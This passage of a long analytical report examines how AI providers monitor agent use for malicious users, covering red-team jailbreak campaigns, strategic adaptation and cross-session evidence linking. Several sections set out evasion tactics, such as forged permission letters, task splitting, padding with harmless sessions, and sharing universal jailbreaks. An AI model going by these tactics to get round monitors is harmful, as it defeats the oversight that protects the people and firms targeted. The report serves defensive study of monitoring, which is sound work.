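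The number of false alarms also varied widely. On records from before any wrongdoing began, most models flagged one of 48 innocent employees, while Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39. The main ranking covered only two guilty employees, so the best models differ from the rest only in how they judged one innocent man. Wrongly flagging him is still a relevant mistake for deployers, who also see criminals use stolen accounts.

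An investigator might want an explanation of why a model flagged someone, but such explanations are uncertain too. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) examined detectors trained on CERT data. A result that held for one detector recurred in only one of three further versions trained from different random starting points.

### Evaluating a detector when nobody knows who is guilty

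An employer that installs a detector usually doesn't know how many insider threats it has. Greitzer and Ferryman suggest that one to five of every 10,000 employees might be of interest to investigators. They discuss several ways to test a detector without knowing the true number, though each measures something slightly different from accuracy.

One way to test a model of insider risk is to compare its ratings with those of experts. Ten experts rated the risk in 24 invented cases and agreed with one another fairly well. A model that weighted the warning signs explained 60% of the variation in their ratings, while a simple count of the signs explained 26%. This shows that the model can approximate experts' ratings, but the experts may themselves be wrong about what insiders are like.

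Another approach is to add known offenders to the data, as DARPA did. Greitzer and colleagues looked for signs of personality in the emails of 167 ordinary people, then added writing by six notorious ones, including the double agent Aldrich Ames, Benedict Arnold and Adolf Hitler. The six had the highest scores for neuroticism. But Greitzer and Ferryman acknowledge that the added samples differed from the emails in format and period (Arnold wrote in the eighteenth century), so the method may have detected those differences as much as treachery.

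Their most practical suggestion is to mix the highest-scoring people with a random selection and ask experts to judge them all without knowing which is which. In their example, the experts consider 24 of the 50 highest-scoring people worth investigating, and one of 50 chosen at random. Dividing 24/50 by 1/50 gives an "enrichment ratio" of 24, meaning that a search without the scores would have to cover 24 times as many people to find the same number worth investigating.

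A deployer could do this with accounts without knowing the total number of malicious users. However, the ratio is very unstable when the random group contains so few cases. If the experts had picked out two people from that group instead of one, the ratio would have been 12.

Prediction is even harder to evaluate, because acting on it changes the result. If an employer helps a troubled employee and no theft follows, nobody can tell whether the help worked or the prediction was wrong.

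### Which findings carry over to deployers

A deployer that offers an agent to the public has much less data for a baseline than an employer does. A new account has no history, let alone Reidy's six months, and a user whose account the deployer closes can open another. Even a long history may be a poor guide if the user gives the agent a different kind of job each week.

Comparing users with one another can partly replace comparing each user with their own history. In Senator and colleagues' September tests, the same method compared each employee's day either with that employee's other days or with everyone else's activity that day. Comparison with the employee's own days put 72 of the 98 malicious user-days in the top 5,000, while comparison with everyone else put 57 there. But in the top 500, which investigators might read, comparison with everyone else put 20 and comparison with the employee's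 own days put three.

That result comes from a single organisation, whose members have far more in common than the users of a general-purpose agent. A hired tester looks very unusual compared with people who want recipes and spreadsheets, but ordinary compared with other testers. A deployer would therefore need to know a user's line of work for the comparison to be useful, and verified identity can provide that information.

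Deployers also lack personnel records on their users. The closest equivalent to Reidy's Friday printing is a security tester who scans a client's network the week after the contract ends. The commands are the same as the week before, so only someone who has the contract can tell that the tester's authorisation has ended. Enterprise customers have both contracts and personnel records, and can build individual baselines for long-serving staff.

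In other ways, the deployer has better evidence than any of these programmes did. The Oxford detector counted file requests and had no access to what people wrote. A deployer can often read the request, the documents and every command in plain language, which helps most with careless users. A sudden burst of copying could have many explanations, but fewer if the user has asked the agent to copy the customer list before the company closes his account.

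A deployer can also stop a task partway through, whereas most of these trials examined records of past events. The deployer can judge requests as they arrive, so it doesn't have to predict who will turn dishonest. The FBI's failure is therefore weak evidence against monitoring tasks, but stronger evidence against restricting people based on a profile before they have asked the agent for anything suspicious.

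Deterrence probably carries over less well. According to Reidy, only about 5% of the 65 espionage cases involved people who had joined with bad intentions. The rest had been honest employees with careers to lose, and a timely reminder might have stopped some of them. Someone who opens an account to steal has little to lose except the account. Warnings may still work on an enterprise customer's staff, or on a curious user who hasn't thought about whether they have permission.

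Deployers need a comparison group of honest users even if they don't know who their users are. Studies of banned accounts lack one, which is the same fault Randal found in the early insider research. Deployers are better placed to correct this than the FBI was, because they have records of many ordinary tasks in the same form as the malicious ones. For hacking, verified security professionals could serve as the control group. Counting how often they write malware or move between machines would show which apparent signs of an attack are a normal part of security work.

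## How malicious users adapt to monitoring

Even a fair test on malicious and honest users only measures how well a monitor would have done in the past. The monitor will probably do worse in the future, because some of the people it flags will work out why and change what they do. For example, if a deployer blocks a thief's task because it came without a letter of permission, the thief can forge one before trying again.

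Machine learning normally assumes that new cases will resemble the training data. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) drops that assumption and treats classification as a game between two players.

### Paying to look legitimate

The first player, the Jury, publishes a classifier. The second, the Contestant, studies it and may change his features before the Jury classifies him, at a cost known to both. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, the number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, but if a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

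In the model, x stands for the user's real features and y for the features he shows. The classifier's verdict, f(y), is +1 if it accepts him and −1 if it rejects him, and c(x, y) is the cost of making x look like y. The user picks the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

A user gains 2 by being accepted instead of rejected, so a user whom the classifier would reject changes his features only if he can pass by giving up less than 2. The Jury, which chooses the classifier, aims to classify users correctly. It therefore needs the rule that is most accurate after users have changed their features, which may not be the rule that best fits past records.

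In an invented example, 100 thieves and 900 hired testers ask an agent to probe login pages. Passing the monitor is worth $200 to each thief, and the deployer is choosing between two rules.

| The deployer flags | Thieves flagged in past records | Testers flagged in past records | Cost of avoiding the flag | Thieves flagged once they know the rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tasks with no letter of permission | 90 of 100 | 180 of 900 | $5 | 0 of 100 |
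| Accounts under six months old | 70 of 100 | 270 of 900 | $600 | 70 of 100 |

In past records, a missing letter is a better signal of malicious intent than a new account, with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 against 2.3. But once the thieves know the rule about letters, they all forge them, and the rule flags only the 180 testers who didn't attach one. The rule about new accounts works as well as before, because no thief will spend $600 to get around it for a gain of $200.

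As more thieves attach a letter, it also stops being evidence against malice. At first, 10% of thieves and 80% of testers attach one, so a letter divides the odds of malice by eight. Once every thief attaches one, and testers still do so 80% of the time, a letter raises the odds of malice by 25%.

A signal therefore stays useful if the cheapest way to fake it costs a malicious user more than he gains by passing. If someone sells stolen access to old accounts for $50, the second rule fails as well. It also fails against a thief who expects to make $10,000.

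Evading detection can make an attack less useful rather than more expensive. A spammer who removes a link to malware makes the message look less suspicious but defeats its purpose. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier, even with only a little gaming and a rough estimate of what spammers would lose by changing their messages. Similarly, a thief can easily leave the word "steal" out of his instructions, but he still has to take the customer records if he wants to sell them.

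### The cost to honest users

For some kinds of cost, Hardt and colleagues show that the best rule is a simple threshold, set high enough to allow for faking. Suppose each extra month of apparent account history costs $50 and passing is worth $200. A user can then afford to fake just under four months. The deployer therefore has to demand seven months to admit only users with more than three months of real history. An honest tester with five months must spend $100 to fake the other two.

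*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, any gain in an institution's accuracy raises the expected burden on people who deserve to pass. Deployers accept this trade-off in practice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, but can also create friction for harmless users.

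Finding the best rule is also hard. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general cost functions, no efficient method can get reliably close to it, assuming P ≠ NP, a standard conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a locally optimal rule can be hard to find. A more basic problem is that a deployer doesn't know how hard it is for users to fake or what they stand to gain.

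A deployer could keep the monitor's rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues warn that information may leak and that outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions. A user learns something about the monitor each time it blocks a response. If the deployer records a flag without blocking anything, the user learns less but gets the help he asked for.

### The main kinds of adaptation

The easiest way for malicious users to adapt is to lie about their purpose. OpenAI's policy forbids malicious work however the user frames it, but a monitor still has to recognise that work despite the lie.

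Splitting a task takes more effort because the user must understand it well enough to divide it and combine the results. OpenAI describes this risk as "under-studied". Its threat model for GPT-6 Astra covers users who combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

A malicious user with several accounts can keep each one below the level of suspicion at which a deployer acts, and can continue on another if one is banned. OpenAI acknowledges that its identity checks may not stop banned users from returning under new names.

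A malicious user with stolen credentials gets someone else's good history, and possibly their permissions. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats to Astra, and requires individuals to turn on extra account security before using its advanced security functions. This makes accounts harder to steal, but doesn't help if the owner misuses the account.

A user can also move to an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run it on their own computers. Nobody else then needs to see the task, so the monitor's accuracy no longer matters. The user has to pay for hardware, however, and may have to accept a less capable model. The platform developer in the chikungunya case did something similar by switching to more permissive models.

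Malicious users have more reason to switch to unmonitored models when those models are nearly as capable as monitored ones. In February 2026, OpenAI said it expected powerful dual-use hacking capabilities to spread rapidly, and that helping defenders would therefore become centrally important. It didn't estimate how many malicious users would switch. A deployer would struggle to count them, because its records look the same whether a user has moved to another model or given up.

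### How long red-teamers took to beat OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI has measured some of the effort adaptation takes by paying people to attack its safeguards. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, it ran two campaigns against the reasoning monitor, the second tier of its system. The campaigns used earlier models, and OpenAI set the monitor to block high-risk and harmful content.

The first campaign looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. OpenAI gave the red-teamers six test requests, and they made 21 submissions in 1,375 hours. Fourteen worked on at least four of the requests, and six worked on all of them, or one for every 229 hours of work.

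In the second campaign, red-teamers looked for forbidden content that the monitor failed to block. They submitted 279 reports in 2,151 hours, and expert labellers agreed that 132 were real misses, or about one every 16 hours.

OpenAI concluded that the monitor needed further hardening, but that getting past it took a lot of effort. How much effort depends on the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal, single-message jailbreak in only about ten hours. With up to 200 tries at each request, the jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests.

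Later models had stronger safeguards, and the table includes the results that OpenAI and others have published for them.

| Model or monitor | Who attacked it | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor | OpenAI's red-teamers | 1,375 hours | 6 complete and 14 partial universal jailbreaks |
| GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor | OpenAI's red-teamers | 2,151 hours | 132 confirmed misses |
| GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor | UK AI Security Institute | About 10 hours | A universal jailbreak |
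| GPT-5.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 6 hours | A universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6 | UK AI Security Institute | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private firms | Not given | None that met the criteria |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Over 200,000 GPU-hours | Further jailbreaks, which OpenAI then addressed |

The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including long agent tasks, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the fix, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

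When testing GPT-5.6, the institute could read the monitor's reasoning and exact policy, and see the classifiers' labels as it worked. A criminal wouldn't have this access. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours, and tested the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking turned on, the attack at first succeeded on 10% of tasks, and after OpenAI's fixes it succeeded on none. That last result covers only this attack, so it is weak evidence of how the system would handle one designed after the fixes.

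Private firms found problems in GPT-5.6 that OpenAI had to fix before release, but they found no qualifying jailbreak in Astra. This is some evidence of real progress, although the criteria changed between the two tests.

OpenAI also reports that Astra, without the separate monitors, refused 91.5% of a fixed set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated attackers had written the prompts to beat earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage in the comparison. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra's result doesn't just reflect training against the same attackers. But if each new prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one through.

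### What red-team hours measure

These numbers mostly measure the work needed to defeat part of a system, and they don't give the monitor's recall against real offenders. The miss rate is unknown because OpenAI reports 132 misses but doesn't say how many forbidden requests the monitor blocked. If the red-teamers had tried 264 such requests, the monitor would have missed half of them, and if they had tried 13,200, it would have missed 1%. Either rate would describe only people trying to beat the monitor, and many real offenders may not try.

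A system of safeguards can still work when one layer is weak. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant of the model with its separate biology classifiers turned off rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. Every variant with full production safeguards refused them throughout.

A thief who splits his task into harmless-looking requests, or who persuades the deployer with a forged letter, may not need a jailbreak. He may never produce anything that the red-team campaigns would have counted as a miss.

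The average number of hours spent looking for a jailbreak can also be misleading. OpenAI noticed that skilled groups found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported none. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 229-hour average comes to about $23,000, and the UK institute's ten hours to $1,000. Having to spend $23,000 would deter many small-time criminals, but $1,000 would hardly matter to a group planning a large theft.

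Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can also share it. If 1,000 people use it, 229 hours spent finding it works out to less than 14 minutes per user. But sharing is risky for attackers because OpenAI rewards people who report jailbreaks and tries to fix public ones quickly.

### Whether a monitor that can be beaten still helps

Monitors can still reduce harm by making misuse slower and riskier. OpenAI's system counts strikes against each account. Suppose one attempt in ten gets past the monitor, and the deployer suspends an account after three blocked attempts. The user then has a 27% chance of succeeding before suspension, and would need nearly four accounts on average to succeed once. Each new account takes time or money to set up and may leave a trace, such as a payment method, linking it to the others. A forged letter also leaves a trace, because the client it names can say that it's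 false.

Failed attempts can also make later ones harder, because OpenAI is stricter with accounts it considers higher-risk. Failed attempts by hired testers can count against their accounts in the same way.

The UK institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, some of which kept working through long agent tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI argues that hacking would be impractical if it required a new jailbreak for every turn. That argument is persuasive for jailbreaks that work only once, but it doesn't cover universal ones.

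The users who can do the most damage may also be the best at adapting to monitoring. Suppose there are 90 amateurs who would each cause $10,000 of harm and ten professionals who would each cause $1 million. If a monitor stops 80 amateurs and one professional, its recall is 81%, but it prevents only 17% of the harm.

That calculation assumes that nobody could do harm without the agent. If the professionals could do 90% of their damage without it, the agent would add only $100,000 to the damage each one does, and the monitor would prevent 47% of the harm the agent adds. If the amateurs stopped by the monitor then moved to an open-weight model and did half as much damage there, the figure would fall to 26%.

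The case for using monitoring to stop amateurs is therefore strongest when professionals gain little from the agent, which has become harder to assume. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6's improvements did not necessarily remove the obstacles to attacking well-defended targets. In September, it said that Astra could find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Professionals gain far more from that help than from an agent that only saves them some typing.

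The relationship between skill and danger is less clear. Guru and colleagues found a weak correlation between skill and risk among banned accounts, but the most skilled offenders may have avoided a ban. Anthropic caught the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign despite their careful disguise, but only after they had broken into several organisations.

Professionals can also afford to fake more of the signals. A group that expects to make $1 million from the login page can pay for a forged letter, an old account and ten hours of expert work. It is much harder to fake the owner's answer when the deployer asks whether the owner hired a tester, because the group would have to intercept the question or have someone inside the company.

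## Linking evidence across sessions and accounts

A malicious user who splits a task across sessions relies on the deployer judging each session separately. The deployer can counter this by keeping a record of earlier sessions and combining the evidence. Nine slightly suspicious sessions can together be strong evidence of malice, but only if an honest user would rarely produce nine such sessions.

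### How weak signals add up

Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious, and a monitor flags 90% of malicious users' sessions and 30% of legitimate users' sessions. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so one flagged session raises the odds of malice from 1:9,999 to 3:9,999. If a deployer treats sessions as independent, each further flag multiplies the odds by 3 again. Nine flags in a row multiply them by 3⁹, or 19,683, which brings them to about 2:1.

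Independence here means that, among legitimate users, a flag on one session doesn't make a flag on the next any more likely. Hired testers break this assumption because they do the same kind of work every day. Suppose that 1% of legitimate users are testers, and that the monitor flags their sessions as often as a thief's. If it flags 29.4% of everyone else's sessions, the average for legitimate users is still 30%, so a single flag is as strong evidence of theft as before. But a long run of flags is much weaker evidence than independence would imply, because testers produce such runs as often as thieves do.

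| Flagged sessions in a row | Chance of malice, if sessions are independent | Chance of malice, if 1% of legitimate users are testers |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 6.8% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 66% | 1.0% |
| 12 | 98% | 1.0% |

Among a million users, about 39 of the 100 malicious ones would have nine flags in nine sessions. A deployer that assumed the sessions were independent would expect about 20 legitimate users to have the same record, but about 3,890 would, nearly all of them testers. Watching for longer wouldn't help, because this monitor flags one legitimate user in 100 as often as it flags a thief, so the combined likelihood ratio can't rise above 100. To do better, the deployer needs a signal that distinguishes thieves from testers, such as whether the systems they probe belong to a client.

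Unflagged sessions are also evidence. The monitor leaves 10% of malicious sessions and 70% of legitimate ones unflagged, so if sessions are independent, each unflagged session divides the odds of malice by seven. Two of them would reduce the 66% probability of malice to about 4%. A thief can easily exploit this by adding a couple of sessions with harmless requests, such as asking for recipes.

A deployer that counts only the flags avoids that trick but is unfair to its most active users. Even if a much better monitor wrongly flagged only 1% of honest sessions, an honest user would have an 8% chance of getting at least three flags in 100 sessions and a 58% chance in 300. The deployer therefore has to let old flags expire or weigh flags against how much the person uses the service.

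Questions that reveal nothing about intent separately can be evidence of malicious intent together. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example, quoted by Axios, of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Suppose 5% of thieves and 5% of legitimate users ask each question in a given month. Each question alone then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so does the product of the two. But if 4% of thieves and only 0.1% of legitimate users ask both questions about the same company, the pair has a likelihood ratio of 40.

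A deployer that has kept only a suspicion score for each session can't discover the connection between the two sessions afterwards, because both scores were unremarkable. It needs the text of the sessions, or at least summaries detailed enough to name the company.

### Joining sessions into one record

The simplest way to join sessions is by account. OpenAI counts strikes against each account, and a person reviews some of the high-risk cases. It may temporarily withdraw API access from a company that builds on its models when suspicious security activity passes certain thresholds. If the company gives each end user a safety identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal to have access restored before a seven-day period ends.

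Without these identifiers, everyone who uses the company's product shares one record. Suppose twelve honest people have 25 sessions each, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of sessions. Each person's own record has about a 0.2% chance of reaching three flags, but their pooled record of 300 sessions has a 58% chance.

Safety identifiers are only as reliable as the company's own user accounts. If the company creates identifiers by hashing email addresses, a user with two addresses gets two identifiers. A company that wants to shield a user can also issue them a new identifier at any time.

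To find a user who has spread a task over several accounts, a deployer has to look for something the accounts share, such as a payment method, a proxy, a hosting service or a target. This can go wrong in the same way as the pooled record. In the orthopoxvirus case, linking sessions because they shared a connection would have attributed each customer's work to all of the reseller's other customers.

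Agents make linking more necessary because they can keep their own notes. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly fifty organisations, which Anthropic reported in September 2026, in which an agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Under traditional zero data retention, the attacker's agent would keep its record of the campaign, while the provider would discard the data from each part as soon as it had processed it.

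Even under those agreements, Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results to enforce its policy, so it can still count how often an account has been flagged. But it can't later compare two conversations that the classifiers didn't flag. The 2026 dispute over retention was largely about whether being able to make such comparisons justified keeping the text.

### The 2026 retention dispute

Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect on 9 June 2026, starting with Claude Fable 5. The examples Anthropic gave to justify it differ in how much request history a monitor needs. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker submits small rewordings of the same request, often hundreds, until the model answers one. A monitor could catch this by comparing requests from the same afternoon. State espionage and extortion campaigns may show up only when the monitor compares many requests that look mostly unrelated.

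Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens retained text, and reviewers can't alter the log. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets a two-year limit on keeping flagged material.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation wouldn't run its verified benchmark tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. A bank that let Anthropic store its data would have had to tell its customers about the new vendor and update its contracts. Other firms have strict rules on who may see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. Anthropic says that customers generally understood the security case for retention, and that many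 saw the value of having a person check flags, as long as their own staff did it.

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. In the version for customers with zero data retention, the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the text, encrypted with keys the customer controls. In both, OpenAI would see only an alert's category and severity, and could use these to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer could investigate using its own records and could share text to support an appeal. The one exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report such material.

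The arrangement is less absolute than the August preview suggested. In its current developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for specific customers, after notifying them in writing. It may then move a customer to "Private Retention", under which OpenAI stores the text but no person reviews it unless legally required. It may instead impose "Safety Retention", under which its staff may read text that the classifiers flag, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

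Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, after working on the design with more than 100 customers. The system still required the text to be stored, but let customers store it themselves under their own encryption keys. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention. Anthropic therefore went without retention for those customers for the whole autumn, although only weeks earlier, in the risk report that Axios quoted, it had called retention "essential" for detecting attacks that span several requests. That may have been a reasonable risk if the eligible firms were mostly well known, but Anthropic had already seen misuse involving credentials stolen from such firms.

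The rollout began on 23 November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026), and customers must keep prompts and responses for 30 days. When the monitor finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from its cloud storage or feed into its existing security software. Pogorelec reports that these cases contain no prompts or responses, so the team must look up the conversations itself.

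Some customers will have to give up features because, under the zero-retention form of the new system, Anthropic does not run sessions on its hosted agent service and refuses new batches of requests.

The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who controls the keys | What the provider's staff can see | Who reviews the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company on Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer supplies its own | Flagged text, through a logged process | Approved Anthropic staff |
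| Private Safety Processing, customer storage | With the customer | The customer controls the storage | Category and severity of the alert | The customer |
| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI storage | With OpenAI | The customer, according to the August preview | Category and severity of the alert | The customer |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI | Not stated | Flagged text | OpenAI staff |
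| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | The customer | No prompts or responses | The customer |

### Claims that remain untested

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise that their staff can't see the text, but *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that their software still has to decrypt and read it. The article, written before either system's full release, found that neither company had published an independent audit or its specific criteria for what counts as unsafe. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September and now refers customers to one of its appendices for details of Private Retention.

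A customer that manages its own encryption key can check some of this, because its cloud provider logs every operation that Anthropic performs with the key. The log would show when Anthropic's software decrypted something, but not what the software was looking for.

According to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia considers this kind of system entirely feasible and thinks the difficulty lies in verifying it. One possible solution is remote attestation, in which hardware produces signed evidence of exactly which program it is running. A customer could then confirm that only an approved monitor had read its data. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses this approach in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* and lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the open problems. Updates are difficult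 because a deployer has to change its monitor whenever attackers learn to avoid it, and someone has to check each new version. Letting customers inspect the monitor's rules would also reveal them to any criminal who becomes a customer.

OpenAI's preview and Anthropic's announcement give no recall or false-positive rate for detecting patterns across sessions. These rates may become harder to measure under the new designs. If a bank's staff decide that an alert was caused by a tester they hired, the provider doesn't learn that its monitor was wrong unless they report it. The bank itself sees too few cases to judge the monitor. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, a firm with 5,000 users has an average of 0.5 malicious users, so it could receive no alerts whether or not the monitor works.

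The length of the monitor's memory also matters. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted that Anthropic hadn't said how long the window was when it announced the system. Anthropic also hadn't argued that 30 days was the right length for retention. Suppose the window is 30 days and a thief works once a week. The window never holds more than five of his sessions, so with a likelihood ratio of 3 for each, the estimated chance that he is malicious never exceeds 2.4%, even if the sessions are perfectly independent.

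The deployer could delete the text but keep a running score. That would catch the thief if each session looked suspicious, but it wouldn't connect two harmless-looking questions asked five weeks apart.

Incomplete storage creates a similar gap. Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. If a task is split well, a monitor that checks requests one at a time would flag none of its parts, so only sampled parts would be kept. If OpenAI kept one in ten unflagged requests at random, it would have all three parts of a three-part task only once in 1,000 cases. To detect the split task, a monitor would have to notice the pattern before the text disappeared or rely on some other record of it.

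It is also unclear how far either system can link the accounts of different customers. Anthropic originally argued that evidence must be "correlated across time and accounts". If each customer's text stays in that customer's own storage, a monitor can compare two accounts at the same bank fairly easily. But if a thief used credentials stolen from three banks, some information would have to leave each bank's storage before anyone could connect the accounts. An alert's category and severity would hardly be enough, since they don't identify the target.

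### Costs to honest users and gaps between providers

In the example of a million users, a deployer that stores everyone's text to link the sessions of 100 malicious users also stores the text of 999,900 legitimate ones. Attackers can steal that text, and courts can demand it. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never had their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether a suit against it could cover logs on a customer's servers.

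Moving the storage to the customer therefore reduces the provider's ability to misuse the data, but it is less clear that it reduces surveillance. An employee's conversations are still kept for 30 days, and the employer's security team now has access to them instead of the provider. This may be a small change for a bank, which already monitors its staff for insider threats. But an employee who has asked an agent about a medical problem or a complaint against a manager might prefer a reviewer at Anthropic, who doesn't know them.

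Individuals had much less influence over these arrangements than banks did. Anthropic's June rule didn't affect its consumer plans because Anthropic already retained prompts and outputs from those plans. Axios reported that OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't cover its consumer ChatGPT plans. A freelance tester on a personal plan therefore has weaker privacy than a tester doing the same work at a large bank, and has no employer to tell the provider that the work is legitimate.

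Even a provider that stored everything would see only its own part of a campaign. Suppose a thief divides the nine flagged sessions of the first example equally among three providers. Assuming independence, all nine sessions together would give odds of 2:1 that he is malicious. Each provider sees only three, so it multiplies its prior odds by 27 and puts the chance that he is malicious at about 0.3%. If he uses an open-weight model on his own computer for the most revealing steps, no provider sees those steps.

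Evidence can also be split when several companies sell the same model. According to Pogorelec, Amazon runs Anthropic's new safeguards on Bedrock, Google runs them on the version of Claude it manages, and the data stays within each company's environment. A thief who used Claude through both would leave part of the evidence with each.

Providers sometimes help one another. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to one of the influence operations that Anthropic reported in September. Such a tip has to include something the other company can search for, like an address, a name or a target. The privacy designs hide those details from the provider's staff. The customer can see them, but a bank that finds stolen credentials in its own logs can't search a competitor's logs for the same credentials.

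The company that owns the login page may be better placed than any provider to link the evidence, because the scans and password attempts all reach its servers, whichever model the thief used. It won't see the questions he asked beforehand, but it can recognise an attack it never commissioned, and it could tell a provider which addresses and times to look for.

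## What analysts do with many false alerts

Combining sessions can make alerts more informative, but someone still has to check whether each one is correct. The monitor in the million-task example raises 10,089 alerts a day, of which 90 are correct. If each takes ten minutes to review, the deployer needs about 1,680 hours of review a day, or 210 eight-hour shifts. That is nearly 19 hours for each malicious task found.

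A more selective monitor would make this manageable. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's newer classifiers, the same tasks would produce 500 alerts, or about ten shifts. But a deployer that wants to catch quiet or split attacks has to flag weaker evidence, which will produce more alerts.

### How false alarms become missed cases

If the deployer employs 20 reviewers who can together handle 960 alerts a day, it can queue any alerts beyond that, review a random sample, or raise the monitor's threshold until only 960 alerts come in a day.

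Putting alerts in a queue discards none of them at first, but the queue grows by more than 9,000 alerts a day. If the reviewers take the oldest alert first, one raised at the end of the fourth day will wait 38 days. By then the thief will have the passwords, and the deployer may have deleted the unflagged sessions that would have explained the alert. Reviewing a random sample at least keeps the reviews recent. Either way, the reviewers reach only about nine malicious tasks a day, which reduces recall from the monitor's 90% to 9% for the whole system.

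Raising the threshold works better because it uses the monitor's scores. If the scores of malicious and legitimate tasks follow bell-shaped curves with the same spread, a threshold that produces 960 alerts would still catch about 69 of the 100 malicious tasks. Reviewers would no longer see the other 21 that the monitor used to flag, which are the ones that look most like legitimate work. A threshold at Red would have missed the insider in the Oxford trial. Ranking the alerts has the same effect if reviewers never reach the bottom of the list.

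In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company modelled on Google's published infrastructure to measure how many attacks can be detected when reviewers' time is limited. Simple rules that matched known signs of attack found 73% of the attacks, with 4,640 false positives a day. When analysts could tolerate only 100 false positives a day, the same rules found 1%. A much better detector, limited to ten false positives a day, found 62% of the attacks, but this fell to 32% when Canale multiplied the company's people and traffic by ten.

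### Whether false alarms worsen judgement

Reviewers might also judge each alert less well when most are false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested this with 52 volunteers playing junior security analysts. They were recruited mainly through university computing courses and mailing lists. Each judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which someone logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% (43 of 50) were false for the other. The volunteers did not know the rate or learn whether their decisions were right.

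| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| True alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalations that were correct | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions that were correct | 74% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

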